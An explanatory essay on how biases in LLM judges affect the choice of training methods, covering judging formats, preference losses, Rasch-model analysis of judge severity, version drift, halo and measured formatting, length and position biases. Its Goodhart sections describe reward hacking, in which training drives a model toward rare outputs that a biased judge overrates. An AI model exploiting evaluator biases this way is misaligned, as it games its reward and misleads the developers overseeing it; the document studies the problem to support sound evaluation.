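# Judge bias when automated scores select training methods

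## What it means for a judge to choose a training method

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output in place of a human reader. It receives a question and an answer, usually with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or verdict. Developers use these grades to compare finished models, to supply the signal that a model learns from during training, and to choose between training methods. In the last case, the judge grades the models' answers, but the developers are choosing between the procedures used to train those models.

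Some of a judge's mistakes are random, and others consistently favor one kind of answer, such as longer ones. The harm from a consistent bias depends on how people use the grades.

### Forms of judging

In the simplest form, pointwise judging, the judge reads one answer and returns a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt in which the judge must write out its reasoning and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. For factual questions, the prompt may also include a reference answer, since the judge may be unable to identify the correct answer without one.

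A rubric judge gives a yes or no on each criterion in a list. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts to put in an exhibition. One criterion is that the response contains exactly five artifacts, and another is that it conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the verdicts are combined into one score. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. Ignoring signs, the score is the sum of the weights for merits the judge finds and faults it does not find, divided by the sum of all the weights, so it falls between 0 and 1. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

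A pairwise verdict can depend on which answer comes first, and the meaning of a pointwise "7" is never quite clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that rubrics avoid both problems, though they found that rubric judges still favor their own outputs. Pairwise comparison also needs far more computation when many answers to one prompt all need scores, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, relied mainly on a pointwise scale from 0 to 9.

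A reward model does the same job. It is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to output only a number for any answer. The word "judge" covers both kinds.

Some tasks don't need a judge. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against a set of tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training on such checks as effective for mathematics and coding but hard to extend to work where quality depends on several criteria; its own experiments were in medicine and science. A doctor can tell whether medical advice is clear and suitably cautious, but no simple program can, and doctors are too slow and expensive for a training run. Pombal and colleagues observe that people use a judge because a trusted reference answer is typically missing. A judge's mistakes are therefore hardest to catch on the tasks where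 people most need one.

### Learning from preferences and rewards

After its first training on a huge body of text, a language model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In the classic recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, then train a reward model on human preferences, and finally optimize the assistant against that reward model.

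Each record in preference data contains a prompt, an answer that a rater preferred and an answer that the rater rejected. The rater may be a person or a judge.

A loss function turns the model's behavior on such data into a single number, and training makes that number smaller through many slight adjustments to the model's weights, the numerical values that determine what it writes. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, show how much freedom there is in the choice. Let $\rho$ measure how far the model has shifted toward the preferred answer $y_w$ and away from the rejected one $y_l$, relative to the starting model:

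$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability. The same data can yield three different models, depending on which of three losses is used. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, uses $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. This loss keeps falling as $\rho$ grows, but ever more slowly. The squared loss $(\beta\rho-1)^2$ pulls $\beta\rho$ toward 1 and penalizes overshooting. The hinge loss $\max(0, 1-\beta\rho)$ is flat once $\beta\rho$ reaches 1, so pairs past that point no longer affect training.

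In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a batch of prompts, a judge scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the current model writes each batch, the answers the judge scores change as training proceeds.

Most recipes start from a model that is already decent, and developers often charge it a price for moving away from that starting point. The training objective becomes

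$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. In this objective $\beta$ sets the price. The ideal solution has a simple form: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With a large $\beta$ the rewards barely change what the model writes. With a small one the highest-scoring answers take over, including answers that the starting model almost never produced. Some developers drop the penalty altogether. Liu and colleagues did so after finding that it brought no improvement, and Lambert reports the same habit in many recipes for reasoning models.

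### Three uses of one score

The least consequential use of a judge's score is to pick one of several outputs. For example, a model writes sixteen answers, the judge scores them, and the user receives the top one. The model doesn't change, and a bad pick affects only that answer.

A training run that uses the score as its reward requires many grades. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run of 50 training steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt, with each answer scored on about seven yes-or-no criteria. That makes 12,800 graded answers and roughly 95,000 verdicts, and the judging cost about $12. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, which comes to more than a million grades, and by default they used as many machines for a reasoning judge as for the model in training. A single grade has little effect in such a run, but any pattern the grades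 share affects what the model learns.

The third use of a judge is to rank whole training methods. A method may be a loss function, a reward, a data recipe or an order of training stages. Developers train a separate model with each method, have it answer a fixed set of prompts, and average the judge's scores to get the method's score. They keep the method that scores highest and may use it to train many later models, so an error in the ranking can affect those models too.

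This makes two nested loops. The inner loop is the training run, which adjusts weights by following the slope of a loss or reward. The outer loop is the method search, which proposes a method, carries out a complete training run and reads off a score. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents run the outer loop on benchmark scores. It notes that this loop has no slope to follow, so the search can only try a recipe, observe a noisy score and keep the change if the score went up. The paper calls this "stochastic black-box hill climbing". A judge can be used in either loop or both.

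### A small search from proposal to winner

Suppose a team has an assistant model and 10,000 preference pairs from human raters. It has been training with the DPO loss and wants to know whether another loss would do better. It holds everything else fixed: the starting model, the pairs, the training settings, 100 test prompts and a judge that scores answers from 1 to 10. (The figures here are invented, but the steps are those of real searches, such as the one in which Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose about 100 loss functions and also grade the resulting models.)

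The team first trains a baseline model from the starting model, using the pairs and the DPO loss. The baseline model answers the 100 prompts, and the judge grades each answer. The average grade, 7.2, is the score to beat.

Next, a proposer, who can be a person or a language model, reads the record of losses tried so far and their scores, then writes a new loss as a few lines of code. A quick test checks that the code runs and returns a valid number. If it fails, the proposer gets the error message. The first proposal is the hinge loss. A second training run uses the same starting model and the same pairs, changing only the loss, and the resulting model's answers average 7.1. The team adds that result to the record, and the proposer tries the squared loss. After a third run and another 100 grades, the average is 7.4. The team adopts the squared loss because it scored highest.

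The three training runs and 300 grades produced a method and its score. The team can't tell from that result why the third model's answers scored higher. The judge had no part in training in this search, since the pairs came from people. If the team had been comparing reinforcement learning recipes with the same judge as the reward, the judge would have influenced how every model was trained and then ranked the models.

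### Noise and bias

Whether the squared loss really is better depends on how the score relates to true quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write a measure as the goal (here, true quality) plus a discrepancy. Part of a judge's discrepancy is noise, which is random error in either direction. If the random error on one answer is typically 1.5 points, the error on an average of 100 answers is about 0.15, and the error on the difference between two such averages is about 0.21. The winning margin was 0.2, so a rerun could easily reverse the order. With 10,000 prompts, the error on each average would shrink to 0.015. Noise also tends to inflate the winning score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, caution that this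 biases their best result, the top of roughly 150 scored methods, upwards.

Bias is the part of the discrepancy that more grading does not remove. Suppose that training with the squared loss produces longer answers and that the judge scores them 0.3 points too high because of their length. The model's true average is then 7.1, below the baseline's 7.2, but the judge's scores still favor it, and grading ten thousand prompts would only estimate its inflated average more precisely.

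A judge's bias can change which training method is chosen only if it affects some methods' scores more than others. A judge that scores everything half a point too high leaves the methods in the same order. Pombal and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they test whether judges favor their own outputs. They divide the rate at which a judge overrates its own answers by the rate at which it overrates those of unrelated models, so a judge that is equally lenient to both gets a ratio of 1.

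### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it in order to control something. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four kinds of failure, and this is the causal kind. In the regressional kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. In the extremal kind, optimization pushes into a range where the correlation no longer holds. In the adversarial kind, something manipulates the measure.

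The law describes a tendency whose strength varies. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if quality and discrepancy both follow bell curves, and quality varies more, selecting harder on the measure keeps raising true quality. When the two are independent and quality has twice the variance of the discrepancy, each additional point of score brings about two thirds of a point of true quality. They also construct a case where rare, enormous discrepancies occur alongside low quality, and the same selection drives expected quality down to its minimum.

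A bias that is tolerable in the grade of one answer may therefore not be tolerable when thousands of grades decide how models are trained. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example that shows this. A model gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature. If C has this feature in full and the others lack it, which is one choice of values that fits the example, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This reward would look fine in a check on typical outputs, because it correctly ranks A above B and C rarely appears. Mild optimization helps. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the formula for the ideal solution, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82 as A displaces B. With the same bias but stronger optimization, at $\beta = 0.01$, C makes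 up more than 99% of the output and average acceptability falls to 0.40.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in real training, where high reward goes with real quality until strong optimization reaches kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem appears both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of several outputs. Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers can miss the problem. Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuned judges that reason before scoring with ones that do not. On fixed answers, the two kinds differed only modestly in their agreement with a stronger reference judge, but when used as rewards, they produced models that the reference judge rated very differently. A method search adds another round of selection to whatever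 happens inside each run, and far fewer experiments have measured the effect of a judge's bias on that selection.

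## Modelling the judge as a rater: the many-facet Rasch model

The mark an essay receives in an exam depends on both the essay and how strict the examiner is. Examination boards faced this problem long before language models began grading, and the many-facet Rasch model is a standard statistical tool for separating the two effects. Applied to a judge that scores training methods, it shows which of the judge's biases cancel out when the methods are compared and which remain.

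### The equation and its terms

In 1960 Georg Rasch published a model for tests in which every answer is right or wrong. In this model, the logarithm of the odds that a person gets an item right equals the person's ability minus the item's difficulty (Winsteps, *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*). For work that has to be graded, an early memo, *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, proposed adding a term for the judge's severity and estimating it together with ability and difficulty. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the examinee, the item or the judge. The first full statement of the approach was Linacre's (1989) doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*.

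For a judge that scores the outputs of training methods, the equation is

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_m - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives a score of $k$ to method $m$'s answer on item $i$, and $P_{k-1}$ is the probability of the next score down. The developers want to know $\theta_m$, the method's quality. An item can be a prompt or a rubric criterion, and its difficulty $\delta_i$ is high if good scores on it are rare whichever method answers. The severity $\alpha_j$ is the judge's constant tendency to score low, and is negative for a lenient judge. The threshold $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of getting a $k$ rather than a $k-1$. It can differ between scores because the step from 9 to 10 may be much harder than the step from 5 to 6.

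Everything on the right is in logits, the unit of log-odds. At 0 logits the two neighboring scores are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of the higher one by about 2.72. If there are only two scores, low and high, 1 logit means a 73% chance of the high one and 2 logits an 88% chance. The logit scale has no top or bottom, whereas an answer that already has a 10 on a 1-to-10 scale cannot gain from a more lenient judge.

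Thomas Eckes analyses a real exam in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). Eighteen raters scored essays by 307 learners of German on a four-level scale, and the estimated thresholds between the levels were about −3.6, −0.1 and 3.7. When a rater of average severity scores a learner whose proficiency is 2 logits, the third level is about eight times as likely as the second, because 2 − (−0.1) = 2.1 and $e^{2.1}$ is about 8. The strictest rater had a severity of 2.4, which lowers the 2.1 to −0.3 and makes the second level more likely than the third. Severities in this group spanned 4.64 logits despite extensive training. One learner's adjusted score fell in the top level, but the raw average would have put that learner one level lower. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that since training does not easily change how judges see things, it is fairer to estimate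 their severity and correct the scores for it.

### Why constant severity cancels

Suppose a judge gives only low and high scores, and the threshold and every prompt's difficulty are zero. The log-odds of a high score are then quality minus severity. If method A has a quality of 1.0, method B has a quality of 0.6, and the judge's severity is 0.8, A's answers get a high score 55% of the time and B's 45%, so the scores favour the better method.

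The equation so far assumes that the judge is equally severe toward every method. Subtracting a further term $\phi_{jm}$, the judge-method interaction, removes that assumption. This term is the extra severity of judge $j$ toward method $m$, and a negative value means extra leniency. If training with method B produces answers with headings and bullet points, and the judge is 0.7 logits more lenient toward such answers, B's chance of a high score rises to 62%, and B wins.

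A change of judge can have the same effect without any favoritism. If a version of the judge with severity 0.8 scores A, and a newer version with severity 0.2 scores B, B gets a high score 60% of the time and again appears better.

| Who scores the methods | Log-odds for A | Log-odds for B | High scores, A | High scores, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, severity 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 55% | 45% |
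| The same judge, 0.7 more lenient toward B | 0.2 | −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5 | 55% | 62% |
| Severity 0.8 for A, severity 0.2 for B | 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 55% | 60% |

Subtracting B's log-odds from A's gives the general rule:

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B) - (\phi_A-\phi_B) - (\alpha_{\text{judge of }A}-\alpha_{\text{judge of }B})$$

If one unchanged judge scores both methods, the last bracket is zero however severe the judge is. The middle bracket is zero only if the judge treats both methods alike. In the example, A is truly better by 0.4 logits, so the order reverses if favoritism and the version change together favor B by more than 0.4 logits. It takes less bias to reverse the order when two methods are closer in quality, and a search that has already found decent methods mostly compares close ones.

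Even when a judge's severity cancels out of a comparison, it can make the difference between methods harder to distinguish from noise. With a severity of 4, the two methods in the example would get high scores 4.7% and 3.2% of the time. The order is right, but the team would need about 1,300 graded answers per method for the gap to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 200 at a severity of 0.8.

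The cancellation is also exact only in logits, and most teams compare average scores. Suppose half of A's answers have a quality of 3 and half have −1, so the average is still 1.0, while all of B's answers have a quality of 0.6. The judge with severity 0.8 gives high scores to 52% of A's answers and 45% of B's. A judge with zero severity gives them to 61% and 65%. Neither judge favors a method, but their averages rank the methods in opposite orders, because strictness helps a method with some excellent answers and leniency helps one with few poor answers. This doesn't happen when the methods' answers vary about equally in quality.

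### Severity and interactions in practice

Three studies from 2026 have fitted this model to scores given by language models. All three had the judges score a fixed collection of texts, and none used the scores to train a model or search for a method. They therefore measure the bias a judge would bring to a search, but not how optimization would affect that bias.

The largest set of judging data comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 judges from four providers each scored 2,377 student essays three times. The essays included 977 written in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On those essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a range of 219 points. On the English essays, the gap between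 the strictest and most lenient judges' averages was 15 to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

Someone choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores would not have noticed any of this. All 12 correlations on the Portuguese essays were between .47 and .56. A correlation does not change when every score moves by the same amount, so two judges with the same correlation can give scores 200 points apart.

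For a method search with one fixed judge, though, this large difference matters less than how harsh or lenient particular judges are toward particular essays, beyond their overall severity. In the same study, Sunkavalli split the variation in scores into its sources. Differences between essays accounted for 57%, differences in severity between judges for 17%, and this judge-by-essay effect for 14%, not counting random variation between repeated scores. The standard deviation was about 64 points for severity and about 59 for the judge-by-essay effect.

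In a search over training methods, a judge's quirks about individual answers would average down to about 6 points over 100 answers, but a preference for something that one method puts into all its answers would not average out. The essays came from students rather than competing training methods, so Sunkavalli's figures cannot show how much of the 59 points would remain after averaging. Research on judges' style and length preferences addresses that more directly.

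A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the work. On the Portuguese essays, judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Part of that gap is an artifact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human scored too low by accident. Sunkavalli therefore ran a check on the English essays, sorting them by one human rater's scores and measuring the judges' error against a second rater's. The pattern appeared in two of the four essay sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the last. Where it holds, it shrinks the score differences between good methods that a late-stage search depends on, though it does not reverse them by itself.

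In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested for interactions directly. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The comments came from a collection that 11,143 people had already annotated, and Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's position on the scale at the value derived from those people's ratings. They estimated whether each model was stricter or more lenient toward comments about each of 14 identity groups. Of the 126 estimates, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' overall severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

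With up to 5,990 comments per model, even a modest interaction can be significant, so the count is better evidence of how common these effects are than of how large they are. Still, the identity group in this study, like a method's style in a search, is a feature of the text that shifts the judge's standard, and a single severity estimate misses that shift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) likewise criticizes common versions of the model for holding a rater's severity constant across everyone the rater scores.

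Human raters also show interactions, and in the German exam these involved criteria more often than examinees. About 4% of the rater-examinee combinations deviated substantially from what the equation predicted, against 19% of the rater-criterion combinations. Sachdeva and Boudol found something similar in their nine models, where 30 of the 90 model-question combinations were significant. If a team drops a criterion from its rubric or changes the weights, it changes which of these interactions count toward the total.

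Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change a leaderboard that ranked 12 judges by their agreement with human scores. Sixteen pairs swapped places, but no swap was statistically significant. The largest involved a difference of .029 in the agreement measure, below the significance threshold of .107. Because the leaderboard ranked judges rather than the candidates they scored, this result is no evidence that biased judges leave the order of training methods intact. Sunkavalli also points out that the test could detect only large reversals.

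### When the judge changes during a search

A search can run for weeks, and the team in the earlier example kept its baseline's score of 7.2, which came from a particular version of the judge, as the number to beat. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays, and in each pair the two judges differed in severity by more than chance could explain.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score (scale of 1,000) |
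|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the shift is unpredictable even within one family, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. A team that scored its baseline with Sonnet 4.5 and its new methods with Sonnet 4.6 would have seen a drop of 133 points with no change in quality. With a baseline scored before the Nova update, a new method that made no difference would have looked like a large improvement when scored after it. All the judges ran on a hosted platform, so some of each shift may come from the provider's serving software rather than the model, but either cause would distort a comparison across the update.

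Further statistical analysis cannot repair such a comparison afterwards. If the old version scored only method A and the new version scored only method B, the data determine only A's quality minus the old severity and B's quality minus the new severity. Countless combinations of quality and severity fit those two numbers equally well. The Council of Europe chapter calls this a disconnected design, in which a harsh rater cannot be distinguished from a rater who was given weak examinees. Having raters score some of the same work is enough to fix this. In the German exam, one rater rescored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without that rater, the others would have split into three groups, and severities could not have been compared across groups.

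The equivalent for a method search is to keep the baseline's answers as well as its score, and have the new judge regrade those answers. The old judge may no longer be available. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4, so that model never scored the English essays.

Agreement with human scores changed along with severity in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected updates to change only severity. Agreement was measured by quadratically weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Tracking agreement would therefore give a team some warning of a new version, but comparing the two versions' scores on the same essays works better. With 20 essays, that comparison had at least an 86% chance of catching each of the four larger shifts, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays.

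Changing a model's prompt can change its severity as if it were a different judge. When Sunkavalli's judges gave one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity on the same Portuguese essays changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the instructions barely changed the judges' ranking by severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions and found that four of the nine models became significantly stricter. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a step on the scale fell by almost half. A team that improves its judge's prompt halfway through a search has to rescore everything it scored with the old prompt.

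### Fit statistics, agreement and halo

The fitted equation predicts an average and a standard deviation for every score, and we can check the judge by comparing these predictions with the actual scores. Each score's standardized residual is the actual score minus the predicted average, divided by the predicted standard deviation. A judge's outfit is the plain average of the squared residuals over all its scores. Infit is a weighted average of the same squares, with more weight on scores that have a larger predicted standard deviation. Both should be close to 1, and a common rule of thumb is that values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable.

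Infit and outfit differ in how they treat a single very unexpected score. An excellent answer that lies 3.2 logits above the judge's severity has a 96% chance of a high score. If the judge gives it a low score anyway, the squared value is about 24.5, enough to move the outfit of a short series noticeably. Infit gives that score a weight of only 0.04, so it contributes about 0.9. Infit is therefore better at detecting a steady accumulation of odd scores, and outfit is better at detecting rare, extreme ones.

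Infit and outfit values well above 1 indicate an erratic judge, and values well below 1 indicate one that is too predictable. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, raters who avoid both ends of the scale usually have values noticeably below 1. Halo can have the same effect. A judge with halo lets its overall impression of an answer influence scores that should be separate, so an answer that reads smoothly also gets a good mark for accuracy. Eckes and Jin (2022) warn that these statistics often fail to provide conclusive evidence of halo.

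In a method search, halo makes a narrow gain look broad. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and a new method improves only the formatting, by one point. The average should rise by 0.2. If the better formatting also leads the judge to raise the other four scores by half a point each, the average rises by 0.6, and the method appears to have improved on every criterion. A method that improved accuracy without changing the judge's overall impression would gain much less.

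Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's scores on different criteria after the equation has accounted for the essay's quality. The planned comparison suggested that judges had slightly more halo than trained human raters, but it compared judges on the Portuguese essays with humans on the English ones. When both scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the typical judge had less halo than the two human raters. On one set the judge's halo was .19 and the humans' were .36 and .47, and on the other it was .37 against .53 and .59. Sunkavalli treats the question as open because the second comparison was not planned. Asking for each criterion in a separate call cut the typical halo of six inexpensive judges from .31 to .16.

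Agreement between judges can also be high when something is wrong with their ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the nine models' ratings alone, and it put 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of .916. On a working scale, the thresholds between answers rise in order, so each higher answer is harder to reach than the one below it. The models' thresholds for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no overall order, so some of the middle answers were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758 (1 is perfect agreement). They were misusing the scale in similar ways. When an item's thresholds are disordered like this, a gain of one point may not correspond to any particular gain in quality.

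Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied the leftover errors in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They used 1,600 news summaries by 16 automatic systems, which eight people had rated for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open-weight judges rated the same summaries. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the human and machine ratings, then computed how far the ratings for each summary and dimension typically fell from the model's predictions. A large distance means that a summary remained hard to judge on that dimension after accounting for its quality and the raters' severity.

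Human and machine estimates of quality had a rank correlation of .371, but for this residual difficulty the correlation was only .089. When the comparison included only the three human experts and the seven largest judges, the correlation rose to .688 for quality but was still only .092 for difficulty. The judges had the most trouble with consistency, where 75% of cases counted as hard for them and 51% for the humans. For coherence, 35% of cases were hard for the judges and 57% for the humans. Judging consistency requires checking a summary against its source, which Cong and colleagues suggest the judges found difficult.

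Summaries from systems that copy sentences out of the article were hard for the judges in 52% of cases and for the humans in 39%. For systems that write their own sentences, the figures were 49% and 54%. This smaller detail is the most relevant to method selection because it shows that a judge's reliability relative to a human's can depend on the kind of system it scores. It does not amount to an interaction as the equation defines it, because residual difficulty measures the size of errors but not their direction. The largest of these judges had 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the much stronger models now available to developers.

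### Biases that every judge shares

If the only judge is the one that is 0.7 logits too lenient toward method B's formatting, no fit statistic will detect this bias. The scores are exactly what an unbiased judge would give to a method with a quality of 1.3, so the fitted equation gives B a quality of 1.3 and the fit is excellent.

Adding judges helps only if their biases differ. Suppose ten judges all favor B by 0.7. The equation gives the same predicted probabilities if B's quality is 0.7 higher and all ten interactions are zero. No amount of data from these judges can distinguish the two explanations, and because interactions are usually centered on zero, the software will report the second, which is wrong. A partly shared bias can also make a fair judge look biased. If three of four judges favor B by 0.7 and the fourth is fair, the average leniency is 0.525. The model adds this to B's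 quality, so the fair judge's estimated bias is 0.525 against B.

The model can also measure a judge's severity only relative to the other judges, because adding the same constant to every quality and every severity leaves the equation unchanged. The Council of Europe chapter shows how this can mislead people who rely on agreement. Two of the German raters gave identical levels to 12 of the 20 essays that both had read, and their scores had a correlation of .84, but they were the two strictest raters in the group. They agreed because they were harsh in the same way, and they had underrated nearly everyone compared with their colleagues. If the whole group might be too harsh, the chapter recommends bringing in benchmark ratings from outside the group.

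For language models, that means human scores. Sachdeva and Boudol's results include biases that only the human scale exposed. All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human annotator, and their thresholds were lower still for comments about Muslims. If the models had defined the scale themselves, their average severity would have been set to zero by convention, and their shared extra readiness to flag comments about Muslims would have made those comments appear more hateful. The rank correlation of .916 between the two scales is little evidence against such a shift, because it covers thousands of comments about many groups and can stay almost unchanged when the scores for one group move. In a method search, a shift affecting one method's outputs can be hidden in the same way.

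Human anchors also have limits. An interaction measured against human raters shows that the judge differs from them, but not who is right. The annotators may have been too slow to recognize hostility toward Muslims, for example. In Sunkavalli's study, the human scores for the Portuguese essays came from commercial or public correction websites, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them, so the study treats them as a reference point for the scale rather than as the truth.

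Human grades for method A's answers help estimate the judge's severity, but they don't show how the judge treats method B. Detecting the judge's leniency toward B's formatting requires an anchor set that includes answers from B, or at least answers formatted the same way.

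## Which biases current judges show, and how large they are

Measuring a judge's preference for headings or length requires care because longer or better-organized answers are often better. Researchers therefore try to change one feature of an answer without changing its quality.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built pairs of answers that deserve a tie and had five judges compare them. A judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it prefers the other answer. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a judge with no consistent preference gets about 0.

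*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses JudgeBiasBench to test 18 judges, seven of them reward models, for 12 biases. The researchers started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. For most style biases, a language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained the stylistic feature being tested and the better one lost it. The flip rate is the percentage of originally correct verdicts that become wrong.

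Flip rates include some noise, since an inconsistent judge will change a few verdicts regardless of the rewrite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an overall flip rate of 10.2%, with 384 right verdicts turning wrong. But 291 wrong verdicts turned right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a flip rate of 35.2%, fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. The benchmark may also understate the biases of strong judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked most of the altered pairs, and Zhou and colleagues dropped those where its verdict no longer matched the human one, which would remove pairs where the bias had made Gemini's verdict wrong.

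### Formatting and length

Soumik tested for formatting bias by pairing plain prose with the same content in Markdown, and for length bias by pairing an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added no facts.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
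| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had the largest effect of the biases Soumik compared, and every judge favored the formatted answer. If we count a tie as half a win, a score of +0.40 means the formatted answer wins 70% of the time, and +0.76 means 88%. In log-odds, those advantages are about 0.85 and 2.0, both larger than the 0.7 logits that reversed the order of two methods in the earlier example. Formatting may affect a judge less when it grades answers one at a time than when it sees both versions side by side.

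The judges' preference for Markdown is hard to explain by readability alone. In a small check, two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time, a gap of up to 40 points. In JudgeBiasBench, attractive formatting flipped 12 to 22% of correct verdicts by DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 20 to 50% of those by the reward models.

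The direction of length bias is less consistent across judges. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly rewarded padding, while Claude and GPT-4o did not. Claude's −0.12 is only weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers, because with 50 pairs and few ties the standard error is about 0.14. All five judges could recognize useful length, choosing the full version in 88 to 100% of pairs when Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its size. Flip rates for length in JudgeBiasBench also varied widely, from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J 13B, an older model fine-tuned for judging.

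Newer judges still favor long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to each question. For the same question and judge, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after adjustment for which model wrote it. This figure probably overstates the bias, because some longer answers will have been more complete.

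### Presentation order

Soumik measured position bias with two identical answers, so any preference could come only from their order in the prompt. No judge scored above 0.04. Zhou and colleagues got much larger figures by moving the better answer from first place to second. This flipped 8 to 10% of correct verdicts by DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25% by Kimi-K2 and 46% by the small model Qwen3-8B. Reward models score each answer separately, so they have no position bias.

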